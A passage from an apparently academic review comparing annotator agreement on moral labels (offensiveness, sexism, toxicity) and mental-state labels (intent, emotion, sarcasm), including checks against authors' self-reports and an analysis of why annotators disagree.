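The figure for cyberbullying is weak evidence because only 0.7% of the tweets (fewer than 50) had that label. Aggression is the better comparison, although "aggressive" partly describes language as well as evaluating it. The share of positive labels was 74.8% for aggression and 16.1% for harmful intent. Given these shares, the kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 71% on aggression and 84% on intent, so the gap between the kappas was not caused by the correction for chance.

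The choice of tweets probably contributed to the difference in agreement between the questions about aggression and intent. Ziems and colleagues began with about 280,000 tweets and kept only those that an automatic classifier had flagged as hateful or aggressive. This removed most of the easy negative cases for the question about aggression but left many for the question about intent, because friends also swear at each other. Even when annotators judge the same texts, the selection can make one question harder than the other.

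The instructions also made intent easier to identify than usual. Workers saw the whole thread and up to 15 of the author's recent messages to the same people. The definition of harmful intent required that the target had not responded "agreeably as to a joke", so workers could often look for a reply instead of guessing at the author's motives. For aggression, they had to decide whether at least one phrase "could be described as" confrontational, insulting or hostile, among other descriptions. Almost any rude phrase could fit that definition, but the wording doesn't specify how broadly to apply it.

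### No general advantage for intent

| Dataset | Normative label | Agreement | Label for intention | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Bias Frames* | Offensive to anyone | Alpha 0.51 | Intent to offend | Alpha 0.46 |
| EXIST 2025, as described by Arcos and colleagues | Sexist | Kappa 0.28 | Direct or judgemental | Kappa about 0.19 |
| Price and colleagues | No place in a healthy conversation | Alpha 0.26 | Intent to insult or provoke | Alpha 0.39 |
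| Price and colleagues | Needlessly hostile | Alpha 0.36 | Intent to insult or provoke | Alpha 0.39 |
| Ziems and colleagues | Aggressive language | Kappa 0.23 | Harmful intent | Kappa 0.42 |

Annotators agreed less about intention than about the normative label in two datasets and more in the other two. If mental-state labels were generally easier to agree on, agreement should have been higher for intent fairly consistently. These figures don't establish that the two kinds of question are equally hard, because each gap has a plausible explanation in the design of the study. For instance, the two largest gaps in favour of intent come from a question that quality control barely covered and from tweets that a classifier had selected for aggression.

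The normative labels with the lowest agreement were broad. To decide whether a comment belongs in a healthy conversation, a worker has to weigh its tone, substance and good faith, whereas deciding whether it is needlessly hostile is a narrower judgment. A label's breadth may therefore affect agreement more than whether it concerns values or minds. Two datasets are too few to test this properly, but it is consistent with Price and colleagues' data, where agreement on the broad and narrow normative labels differs by 0.10.

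The three text datasets in the table used crowd workers, and trained annotators might produce a different pattern. *MET-Meme* (2022) would allow a comparison because it has labels for the intention and the degree of offensiveness of 10,045 memes. According to *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (2026), at least three graduate students and two research assistants annotated each meme. *BanglaMemeX* (2026) also has labels for offensiveness and overall intent, from three linguistics students who spent an average of ten minutes on each of 3,000 memes.

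### Intentions that follow a familiar form

Some intentions are much easier to recognise than an intent to offend. *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analysed 10,000 short texts with an average of 20 ratings each. Raters first said whether the text was intended to be humorous. They were instructed to look for signs such as a pun or a set-up and punchline, and to ignore whether they found it funny. If they answered yes, they rated how funny the text was, how offensive it would be to people in general and how much it hurt them personally or on someone else's behalf.

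The texts included 2,000 from a collection of jokes, so the researchers knew these were meant to be funny. Men failed to recognise this in 3.8% of their ratings and women in 3.7%. Offence ratings varied much more between groups, and women and older raters tended to give higher scores. Women gave one joke about blinding children an average general offence score of 2.2, while men gave it 0.17.

This is weaker evidence than it seems for the guess that people agree more about minds, because the comparison is uneven. Raters judged offence on a scale but gave a yes-or-no answer for humour. All the texts in the joke collection were jokes, so a rater who answered "humorous" every time would have made no mistakes on them. A joke's form also reveals its purpose, much as "thanks" reveals gratitude. But it doesn't show whether the teller also wants to humiliate someone, which is the intention that matters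 to a moderator.

### How perceived intent changes judgements of offence

Comparing two questions about the same text works best when people answer them separately, but annotators who judge offence often rely on what they think the author meant. In *Whose Words Hurt?*, Almagro, Hannikainen and Villanueva (2021) asked ordinary people to judge how offensive seemingly descriptive statements were when made in different circumstances. The speaker's intent and the effect on the audience changed how participants understood a statement. Whether the speaker belonged to the group the statement was about also changed how offensive both conservatives and progressives found it.

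Participants did not fully recognise the influence of the speaker's identity. When Almagro and colleagues asked them for their general principles, or showed them two contrasting cases together, participants tended to deny that identity was relevant and mostly said that intent was what mattered. Asking annotators to explain their labels may therefore not reveal everything that influenced those labels.

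Dataset builders sometimes link moral and mental-state labels in their instructions. Price and colleagues told workers that comments in a healthy conversation "are made in good faith", so a worker who suspected trolling had a reason to answer no to the first question before reaching the one about intention. Price and colleagues acknowledge that putting all the questions in one questionnaire may also have led workers to associate particular qualities with unhealthy conversation.

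Ziems and colleagues treat harmful intent as one of the criteria for cyberbullying and report a correlation of 0.68 between the two labels, the highest for any criterion. It is unclear how they calculated this, because two yes-or-no labels that apply to 16.1% and 0.7% of the same tweets cannot have a correlation above 0.19.

Annotators may need to infer intent even when nobody asks about it. For *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021), eight gender-studies students labeled messages that people had sent to chatbots. The students reached an alpha of 0.69 on whether a message was abusive, but only 0.26 on whether the abuse was explicit or implicit. They did not label intent, so we cannot use this dataset to tell whether moral or mental-state questions are easier. But Cercas Curry and colleagues note that the students had to infer the user's tone and intention from clues such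 as capital letters and punctuation to tell implicit abuse from harmless remarks. Two students who disagreed about whether "seems so..." was abusive might have shared standards of politeness and disagreed only about what the user meant.

### How moral judgement changes attributions of intent

People's moral views can also affect whether they call an action intentional. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Other participants read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment.

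Of the participants who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. In both versions, the chairman knows about the side effect, doesn't care about it and wants only profit, so the difference in answers must come from the side effect itself.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about the explanation. Some think moral assessment is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. Others think people's desire to blame the chairman distorts their use of a concept that is not itself moral. On either view, two annotators who disagree about how bad a comment is may also disagree about whether its author offended someone intentionally, even if they agree on what the author knew and wanted.

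Knobe's result may apply less strongly to the datasets, because their builders mostly asked about the author's purpose. Harming the environment is not the chairman's purpose, and people who say he harmed it intentionally might still deny that he was trying to. Some commenters are like the chairman, such as someone who posts a cruel joke to amuse her friends, knowing that it will hurt strangers and not caring. She is not trying to hurt them, but an annotator who finds the joke vile may be more likely to say that she intended offence.

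This dependence makes agreement on the two labels more similar. If workers always repeated their answer about offence for the question about intent, both labels would have the same alpha, even though nobody had thought about the author's mind. This could partly explain the close figures in *Social Bias Frames*.

A better experiment would randomly assign annotators to one question or the other, as Röttger and colleagues did with their guidelines, and give both groups the same texts and answer options. Neither answer could then prompt the other. Some dependence would remain, because someone asked only about intent will still notice that a comment is cruel. To measure that influence, researchers could follow Knobe and write pairs of comments whose authors have the same stated aims and knowledge, but only one of which does harm.

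## Checking labels against what the author reports

Annotators who agree that a commenter meant to offend can all be wrong. Their agreement shows that the label is reliable. To find out whether it is also valid, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the annotators. For many mental-state labels, the obvious standard is the author's own report of what she felt or meant. Several projects have collected these first-party labels and compared them with outsiders' labels for the same texts.

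### Emotions in people's own posts

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 729 posts that 123 social-media users in the United States had written in the previous 12 months. The users marked every emotion they believed each of their posts expressed, using the 27 *GoEmotions* categories and "neutral". Six outsiders then labelled each post from a screenshot. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts.

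The researchers took a majority vote among the people and another among the models, and compared each with the authors' labels. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions. It was higher for anger, love and sadness, and lowest for realisation, relief and approval.

The next table gives averages over all the emotions. Precision is the share of the outsiders' labels that the author also chose, recall is the share of the author's labels that the outsiders also chose, and F1 combines the two.

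| Who labelled | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People dissimilar to the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models' advantage comes from recall. They tended to assign more emotions than the authors did, so they found more of the authors' labels, but on average their labels were no more likely to be right than those of demographically similar annotators. Demographic similarity had a statistically significant but small advantage. When Li and colleagues scored each person's answers separately, F1 averaged 0.30 for similar annotators and 0.28 for dissimilar ones.

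For at least half the posts, the majority labels of the three dissimilar annotators scored zero, meaning that they matched none of the author's labels. Some of these zeros probably come from disagreement among the annotators, since three people choosing among 28 options can easily fail to produce a majority for any emotion.

Confusion between similar emotions explains only part of the mismatch. Merging the labels into seven broad groups, such as joy and anger, raised F1 to 0.47 for similar people, 0.45 for dissimilar people and 0.54 for the models. Some of that rise comes from chance matches, which are more likely when each label applies to more posts.

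Many of the badly matched posts gave readers few clues to the author's emotions. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Readers might guess the first two, but a sentence giving a bird's name and species shows little sign of optimism. Other authors chose "neutral" for posts that seemed emotional to readers.

Li and colleagues conclude that outsiders fail to capture authors' private states, but they asked authors only which emotions a post expressed. Someone who felt envious while congratulating a friend could correctly answer "joy". The low figures therefore show that authors and readers interpret the same words differently, not how well people detect hidden feelings. The author's answer carries less weight on what the words express than on what the author felt. If no reader can find optimism in the post about the dove, one could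 say that the author felt optimistic but did not express it.

### Customers who labelled their own messages

Labat, Demeester and Hoste, who had earlier built the corpus of Dutch customer tweets, came closer to asking people about their feelings in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025). They had 179 people act as customers in 12 written conversations each. The participants believed they were chatting with an automated agent, but student workers wrote its replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a good, neutral or bad mood. Afterwards, the participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first conversation.

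Three outsiders labelled 838 messages from one conversation per participant. The outsiders agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.61, but alpha between an outsider and the participant averaged only 0.21.

The second column of the table gives agreement among the outsiders. The third shows, for all the messages to which the participant or an outsider gave a label, how often both did.

| Emotion | Kappa among outsiders | Label shared with the participant |
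|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.65 | 41% |
| Gratitude | 0.96 | 28% |
| Anger | 0.55 | 23% |
| Annoyance | 0.32 | 15% |
| Joy | 0.46 | 13% |

The outsiders agreed almost perfectly with each other about gratitude, but in 56% of the cases where the outsider or the participant labelled gratitude, only the outsider did. This would be expected if the outsiders were responding to the word "thanks". By contrast, more than 70% of the labels for fear, relief and admiration came from the participant alone.

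Random error can't easily explain the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. Suppose that outsiders and participants recorded the same thing and differed only through random slips. If the reliability of the outsiders' labels is a and that of the participants' labels is b, agreement between the two should be roughly

√(a × b)

With a at 0.61, agreement of 0.21 would require b to be about 0.07, which would mean that participants labelled their own messages almost at random. This is a rough check, because the formula is for correlations and alpha only resembles one, but it suggests that the two sides differed systematically.

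The outsiders and participants probably used the labels differently. The outsiders had training and a shared scheme, while the participants had no training. For desire, 91% of the labels came from an outsider alone. Outsiders seem to have marked requests such as "I want a refund" as desire, where participants often chose "neutral". In such cases, both may have understood the customer's state of mind the same way.

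Participants were also acting out invented problems, so someone could write an angry message about a cancelled flight without being angry. And they labelled the first conversation only after finishing all 12, which took about an hour and a half, so they may have misremembered how they felt.

### Writers who began with an emotion

In both of these studies, the author wrote a text and labelled it later. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023) reversed this order for crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,600 descriptions of events. They gave each writer an emotion and asked for a real event that had caused it, described in a sentence beginning "I felt anger when" or "I felt anger because", for example. Writers also rated their appraisals of the event, as psychologists call them, on 21 scales, such as how sudden it was and how much control they had over it.

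Five readers judged each of 1,200 event descriptions after the researchers had replaced the emotion words with dots. The readers guessed which emotion the writer had felt and how she had rated the event. The 5% of readers whose ratings came closest to the writers' received a bonus, which gave readers a reason to predict the writer's answers instead of reporting their own reactions.

Troiano and colleagues averaged the appraisals for each emotion and found that the readers' and writers' averages always differed by less than one point on the five-point scales. This shows that readers know what fear or pride is typically like, which is easier than understanding a particular person. If one sad writer felt fully in control and another felt helpless, readers could confuse the two and still get the average right. Labat and colleagues note that, on single descriptions, the readers agreed with one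 another about appraisals more than with the writers, as also happened in the customer-service study.

### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Sarcasm is a useful comparison because it concerns what someone meant rather than what she felt. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) calls a tweet intended sarcasm if its author considers it sarcastic, and perceived sarcasm if an audience member does.

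*iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic tweets that they had posted. Users had to explain why the first was sarcastic and rewrite it to say the same thing without sarcasm, which discourages careless answers. Three outsiders then labelled some of the tweets, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.39 between any two of them. The study compared the outsiders' majority vote with the users' own labels for 459 tweets.

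| | Outsiders: sarcastic | Outsiders: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The outsiders missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they labeled sarcastic were not meant to be. Oprea and Magdy conclude that third-party sarcasm labels should not be trusted. Yet the counts in the table give a kappa of 0.51 between the majority vote and the tweets' authors, which is higher than the agreement between any two outsiders.

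This is partly because combining three answers cancels some individual error. Allowing for this, a single outsider would reach a kappa of roughly 0.39 with the author, about the same as with another outsider. The customer-service annotators, by contrast, agreed with one another much more than with the participants.

Some of the remaining mismatch may come from different understandings of the word "sarcastic". One author submitted a tweet as sarcastic in which she said that the worst part of quitting cigarettes is meeting old schoolmates at a vape shop. A linguist classed it as overstatement. Of the 777 sarcastic tweets in the full dataset, the linguist classed only 324 (42%) as sarcasm in the narrow sense, which criticises someone, and sorted the rest into types such as irony and satire. The author knows best what she meant, but she has no special authority over which word describes it, so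 an outsider could understand her joke and still not call it sarcasm.

Other mismatches may be small differences in degree, which a yes-or-no label can't show. *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024) introduces a corpus in which both authors and outside evaluators rate sarcasm from 1 to 6.

### How far to trust the author

All these comparisons treat the author's label as correct, although people can be wrong about their own minds. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people often misjudge their current experience, even when they reflect on it carefully. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He sincerely checks, finds no anger and denies it, but she is right, because she can judge his mood better from his face than he can by introspection.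 If that happens often, some mismatches between authors' and outsiders' labels are the authors' mistakes.

Counting these mistakes requires a further criterion. Li and colleagues reviewed the labels that authors gave their own posts and flagged 9.2% as spurious, meaning that nothing in the post could reasonably justify them. They kept these labels because a label that doesn't fit the post may still fit what the author felt. Discarding them would have meant using an outsider's reading to correct the author, when the study was meant to test such readings.

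Authors may also be insincere. Troiano and colleagues acknowledge that a writer who ran out of real memories could have invented a typical event. They asked writers whether the event had happened to them but could not check the answers. Insincerity would be a bigger problem for labels such as "meant to offend", since a commenter accused of abuse has a reason to say she was joking.

The author's report is still useful evidence, because she knows things that the text leaves out. Someone who writes "Great, another on-time train" knows whether her train was late. Her report is probably most reliable when she is asked about a simple intention soon after writing, and less reliable when she is asked about a mixture of feelings months later.

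### What could play the author's part for a moral label

Some labels with moral content can also be checked by asking the author. Trager and colleagues' annotators had to guess whether someone who called the news about abortion "reprehensible" was concerned with equality or with purity. Asking the writer could have settled this. In crowd-enVENT, writers rated how much an event had clashed with their own standards, and whether somebody had broken the law or a social norm. Readers tended to give higher ratings for broken norms than the writers did.

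A writer's own account is strong evidence of whether an event clashed with her standards, but not of whether the event was wrong. The person who called the divorced man a selfish coward can explain what she meant to achieve. If she adds that there was nothing wrong with posting the remark, she is giving one more opinion on the question the annotators were answering. A project that collects moral verdicts therefore needs some other criterion for checking them, if there is one.

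Researchers usually check labels against the majority view instead. That is a proper test of an annotator's predictions about other people, but when she gives her own verdict, differing from the majority shows only that she is in a minority. The majority also depends on who takes part. When Jiang and colleagues had new workers relabel texts for sexism, the new majority agreed only modestly with the original labels. Cercas Curry and colleagues, who studied abuse of chatbots, kept every annotator's label partly because critics say that reducing them to one "correct" answer erases minority perspectives.

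With a written rule, researchers can show that a label is mistaken, but only relative to that rule. Some of the gender-studies students who labelled the chatbot messages considered all sexual harassment sexist, as does a European gender-equality body that Cercas Curry and colleagues cite. Yet only about 22% of the examples labelled as sexual harassment were also labelled sexist. The other 78% would each contain an error if the guideline had adopted that body's definition, but could all be correct if it had treated sexism and harassment as separate.

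Experts could settle more cases if they had a record of being right. A radiologist can build one by comparing her readings of scans with later biopsies, but no later test shows whether an expert in ethics or gender studies was right to call a message sexist. Experts do know relevant facts that anyone can check, for example that an innocent-looking phrase is an old slur. They also disagree with one another. Among the gender-studies students, alpha was 0.96 for racism and 0.84 for sexual harassment but only 0.63 for sexism, the subject closest to their training.

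The closest parallel to the author's report may be the annotator's own answer after reflection. Her first answer might come from haste or a misreading, and she could correct it with more time and context. Researchers could collect both answers and check the first against the second. This would identify mistakes by the annotator's own standards, but two annotators may still disagree after reflection.

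The reflective answer is also not obviously the better one. When Almagro and colleagues' participants compared two cases, they tended to deny that a speaker's identity affects how offensive a statement is, although identity had influenced people who judged a single case. Reflection may have removed a bias, or the participants' theory of offence may have been too simple and missed something that first reactions captured.

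### The same annotator on two occasions

Researchers can also ask an annotator the same question twice. Cercas Curry and colleagues had their eight students relabel a tenth of the chatbot messages.

| Question | Same annotator twice (kappa) | Different annotators (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message abusive? | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| What type of abuse is it? | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Who is the target? | 0.87 | 0.61 |
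| How severe is it? | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Is the abuse explicit or implicit? | 0.72 | 0.26 |

On every question, the students were more consistent with themselves than with each other. Random slips alone would have made them disagree with themselves about as often as with each other, so much of the disagreement must come from stable differences between them. The gap is widest for whether abuse was explicit or implicit, which often depended on the user's intention, so stable differences between annotators are not limited to moral judgments.

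The size of the gaps is uncertain because the two columns use different coefficients and the students relabelled only a sample of the messages. Students who remembered their first answers would also look more consistent than they were. A longer interval would reduce the effect of memory but give students more time to change their minds, and the labels alone would not show whether a different answer was a change of mind or a mistake.

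Self-consistency is a form of reliability, so it can't replace the author's report as the test of whether a label is correct. An annotator who always misses a certain kind of sexist remark would score perfectly for self-consistency on those remarks. A low score is more informative. If an annotator calls a message abusive on Monday and harmless on Friday, at least one of those labels doesn't record a settled view.

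### Moral facts without an agreed test

None of these candidates can check moral verdicts the way an author's report can check labels of her intentions, but moral verdicts may still be right or wrong. Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On their view, whether an act is wrong is a matter of fact, just as whether an author meant to offend is, and every annotator could be mistaken about it. Realists can also point out that the author's report is fallible evidence about her mind.

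The remaining difference is practical. Researchers can ask a commenter what she meant when annotators disagree about it, and most people would accept a sincere answer as strong evidence. But no annotation project has an agreed way to find out whether her comment was wrong, and moral realists disagree among themselves about many acts. A dataset builder who relied on moral argument would first have to decide whose arguments had succeeded, even if, as a realist may believe, careful argument would bring people closer to the truth.

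Researchers can still show that a verdict rests on a factual mistake. An annotator may condemn a comment because she mistook a quotation for the writer's own words, then withdraw the label when she sees the article it was quoted from. Sometimes the author can supply the missing fact. If the user who typed "seems so..." to a chatbot explained that she was only agreeing, a student who had read the message as contemptuous would have a reason to change her label. If the student accepted the explanation but still considered the message abusive, she would be applying a different standard, and the user could not settle whether that standard was correct.

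## Separating error, ambiguity and difference in values

A student who has misread the message and one who applies a different standard give the same answer, and lower alpha by the same amount, until someone explains what the user meant by "seems so...". At least six processes can make annotators disagree like this, and each can affect both moral and emotion labels.

| Cause | Moral label | Emotion label | What would point to it |
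|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator clicks "toxic" by mistake | She overlooks the "not" in "I'm not angry" | She changes her answer when she sees the text again |
| Missing context | "She got what she deserved" may refer to a prize or an assault | "He finally left" may express relief or sadness, depending on who he is | Answers converge once annotators know the facts |
| Ambiguous text | "What a brave outfit" can be praise or mockery | "I can't believe you did that" can express admiration or dismay | Annotators accept both readings |
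| Vague boundary | The guideline on hate speech doesn't say whether a profession is a protected group | The guideline doesn't say where annoyance ends and anger begins | Answers converge once the guideline gives a ruling |
| Different thresholds | Two annotators find a remark slightly rude, but only one calls slight rudeness toxic | Both see a trace of sadness, but only one marks traces | The same people say yes more often across many texts |
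| Different values | One annotator thinks it wrong to mock a religion, and another considers it fair satire | A supporter of a strike sees determination in a striker's post, and an opponent sees anger | Answers follow annotators' moral or political views |

These causes overlap. Context often removes an ambiguity, and a vague boundary lets annotators set different thresholds. Values can also affect a threshold, since an annotator who cares a great deal about free speech may want stronger evidence before calling a comment hateful.

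Slips are the easiest cause to measure. Relabelling showed that they explained only part of the disagreement about the chatbot messages, and the other causes are harder to separate.

### Annotators who reviewed their own disagreements

One method is to show annotators where they differed and ask them why. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this in *ToxiREX* with Reddit comments about major news events. Three annotators read each comment in its thread and answered four initial questions, including whether it might be toxic and whether it had a toxic implication. If it did, each annotator picked what she considered the main implication and recorded, for example, whom it concerned, whether it was negative, and whether it was about that person's or group's circumstances, nature or behaviour.

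The three English annotators, all experts, later reviewed 47 comments on which they had all given the same answers to the initial questions. They could see each other's answers as they corrected their own mistakes and sorted the remaining disagreements. They called answers compatible when each annotator accepted the others' as equally correct. In other cases, they still disagreed but recognised that the other answers rested on a valid reading of the comment.

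| What the annotators described | Identical answers | After correcting errors | Also counting compatible answers | Also counting other valid readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, present or future | 34% | 38% | 77% | 96% |
| Circumstances, nature or behaviour | 38% | 49% | 72% | 87% |
| Negative, neutral or positive | 55% | 77% | 79% | 85% |
| Whom the implication concerns | 68% | 74% | 85% | 98% |
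| The whole description | 4% | 11% | 43% | 79% |

The share of comments with identical answers ranged from 34% to 82% across the eight questions. It rose to at least 72% after the annotators had corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement. For example, one commenter wondered whether God had punished Turkey with an earthquake for its turn towards religious rule. One annotator described harm to Muslim Turks, while the other two described bad behaviour by President Erdogan or his government. They gave different answers because the comment contains both ideas and they had been instructed to choose one main implication.

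Even after this adjustment, more than half of the whole descriptions still differed. The review also covered fewer than a tenth of the 499 English comments and left out every comment on which annotators disagreed about toxicity. They disagreed considerably, with a kappa of 0.35 for English and between 0.32 and 0.60 across the dataset's six languages. The annotators also judged their own work, partly through discussion, and may have preferred to call a difference compatible rather than admit a mistake.

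The review also does not separate ambiguity from differences in values. Annotators disagreed about whether one comment criticised the whole Republican Party or only its far-right Trump supporters. They may have disagreed because of their politics or because the comment was unclear, and Schouten and colleagues would classify both as a difference in perspective.

### Texts that divide annotators

If a text is hard to interpret, it should divide annotators whatever their values. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, tested how well features of a text predict disagreement about its moral content. They used the Twitter and Reddit corpora of moral foundations and about 9,000 arguments labelled for values such as honesty. For each label, they measured disagreement as entropy,

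−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of annotators who chose the label. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when annotators split evenly. If two of three annotators mark a tweet as care and the third marks it as fairness, each of these labels has an entropy of 0.92. The average over the Twitter corpus's six labels is then 0.31.

Text features explained 18% of the variation in this average for tweets, 10% for Reddit comments and 3% for arguments. The strongest predictor in every dataset was complexity, which includes length, readability and abstractness. Annotators disagreed more about ironic texts in both moral-foundations corpora, and less about texts that told a story.

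Some of the effect of complexity may come from the amount of content in a text. A longer comment can express more moral concerns, while a text that nobody associates with any concern has an entropy of zero. The unexplained variation, between 82% and 97%, includes slips, unmeasured text features, and chance variation from having only a few annotators per text, so it is not a measure of values either. The datasets contain no information about the annotators, so Falk and Lapesa could not estimate how much the annotators' beliefs contributed.

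Annotators can disagree widely even when a question has little to do with morals or emotions. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) studied judgements about how one sentence relates to the next when no word such as "because" makes the relation explicit. Ten crowd workers judged each pair, and between them they chose an average of 6.3 different relations for each pair at the finest level of detail. In one example, a writer says that the planet has no room for two factions that both want to dominate it, and that one "must" give way. This could mean that it ought to or that it inevitably will.

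Yung and colleagues review earlier research on this task, which attributes disagreement to ambiguity, background knowledge and unclear definitions, and has not linked it to annotators' demographics. As with curiosity in the customer tweets, wide disagreement need not reflect different values.

### Splitting a label into criteria

Dataset builders can look for vague boundaries by replacing one broad label with several narrow questions. Rair and colleagues did this for selling points in business documents. They had five language models, rather than people, answer nine yes/no questions about each of 4,699 sentences. For each question, they counted how often the models split three to two, using only the sentences that received at least one yes so that many unanimous noes would not hide disagreement.

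The models split three to two on 38% of these sentences for "mandatory requirement", but on only 23% for "perceived quality", which documents often signal with words such as "premium". "Mandatory" can mean required by law, by contract or for the product to work, so a more precise question might reduce the disagreement.

When categories overlap, annotators should be allowed to choose more than one. If a sentence says that software is both faster and more intuitive, annotators may agree that it mentions performance and user experience but disagree about which single label to choose. A more precise definition of either category would not resolve that disagreement. Five human experts assigned one category to each of 389 sentences. Among sentences that fitted any category, they split between performance and user experience on 37.5%, compared with 15% to 17% for the other pairs. The experts did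 not answer the nine questions, so the evidence about individual criteria comes only from the models.

For a moral label, this method could help separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about standards. Annotators might agree that a comment mocks a religious group and contains no slur, yet disagree about whether it is hateful. They would seem to differ over how much these features matter. But this conclusion assumes that people report the features the same way whether or not a verdict depends on them.

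### Reporting a feature and judging a violation

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption with invented rules for clothing at work or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in meals. One group of crowd workers reported whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. Another group read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 workers in each group labelled every item.

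For workers who had not seen the rule, the researchers inferred a violation whenever a worker reported at least one prohibited feature. This is logically equivalent to judging the violation directly, but the inferred violations were more common than those reported by workers who had seen the rule. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Workers who had not seen the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features more often.

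The groups' answers differed significantly on 38% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals on which workers who reported only features had disagreed. For online comments, the answers differed significantly on 3.5% of items, about as many as chance could produce at the researchers' 5% significance level. The evidence for comments therefore comes from the average gap rather than from individual items.

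Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. A third group of annotators reported features after learning the purpose of the task, such as finding clothes suitable for an office or school, and their answers still differed from direct judgements of violation. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. The researchers suggest that people judging a violation give the benefit of the doubt because a mistake could harm someone.

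All the workers came from the same crowdsourcing platform, so different values are an unlikely explanation for the gap between groups. It seems more likely that the question changed their threshold. Classifiers trained on the inferred violations also predicted too many violations compared with people's direct judgements.

The experiment is less informative about moral verdicts, because a worker can decide that a dog is too large for a building's rules without thinking that anyone has acted wrongly. Balagopalan and colleagues also left out features that depend on someone's intentions. People who care about a rule, or who suspect malice, might not give the same benefit of the doubt.

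### Different thresholds for sexism

People who answer the same question also apply different thresholds. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the English part of EXIST 2024, in which 348 annotators judged whether tweets were sexist. One annotator said yes to 10.5% of the tweets she judged and another to 93.0%; the average was 41.8%.

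Some of this spread could come from differences between the tweets, since the annotators worked in 58 groups of six and each group labelled about 57 tweets that no other group saw. But if the groups had received random tweets and everyone had used the same threshold, nearly all annotators would have said yes to between about 22% and 61% of their tweets.

Differences within the groups are better evidence, since everyone in a group judged the same material. Mohammadi and colleagues sorted the annotators into three types by how often they said yes, how often they agreed with the majority and how evenly they divided their answers. On average, the three types said yes to 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets. For 86% of tweets, the six annotators included at least two types.

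Different thresholds alone can produce a low kappa. Suppose two annotators would rank 100 tweets in the same order from least to most sexist, but one labels the top 22 as sexist and the other the top 64. They agree on 58 tweets, and their kappa is only 0.27.

Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether one annotator's positive labels fall within the other's. In this example, all 22 tweets that the first annotator marked are among the 64 that the second marked. If their judgements were unrelated, only about 14 would be. Such a test could show that annotators have different thresholds, but not why. The second annotator may care more about sexism, interpret the definition more broadly or say yes whenever she is unsure.

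### Politics and background as predictors

If values explain disagreement, annotators' beliefs or backgrounds should help predict their labels. Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant association between annotator type and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. They also cite their earlier finding that demographics explain about 8% of the variation in sexism labels. But demographics are a crude measure of values, because people of the same age and gender may hold opposite moral views.

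*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) measured annotators' moral values directly. The researchers asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive online comments were, and then complete a questionnaire about moral concerns such as loyalty and purity. They sorted the participants into six clusters with similar moral values. If these values caused most of the disagreement, people in the same cluster should have agreed much more with each other than with outsiders. On coefficients that correct for chance, agreement in the most cohesive cluster was 0.18 among members and 0.12 with everyone else. In another cluster, members agreed less with each other (0.07) than with outsiders (0.10).

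These figures would probably be higher for ordinary comments, because Davani and colleagues chose many that had divided earlier annotators. The questionnaire may also be too general, because people with similar moral principles can have different opinions about a particular religion, gender or sexual orientation. Comments that mentioned one of these caused more disagreement than comments that expressed a moral sentiment.

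*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues) found stronger links between worker factors and labels when 109 American crowd workers labelled tweets for misogynistic hate speech. In the yes-or-no task, where alpha was 0.15, left-leaning workers called 29% of tweets hateful and right-leaning workers called 42% hateful. Left-leaning workers also matched the experts' labels more often (70% against 63%).

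Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism tended to label more tweets as hateful. This is surprising if workers tolerate the attitudes they share. One possible explanation is that some people tend to say yes, both to questionnaire statements and to questions about tweets. The correlation would then partly reflect this habit rather than a moral view.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers. Several were reluctant to call tweets hate speech because they valued free speech, while one said he preferred to err on the side of caution if a remark would make somebody uncomfortable. But most prioritized the task instructions, partly because they feared losing their pay. Differences in values may therefore affect labels less when the instructions are detailed and the requester can reject the work.

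### Whether values matter more for moral labels

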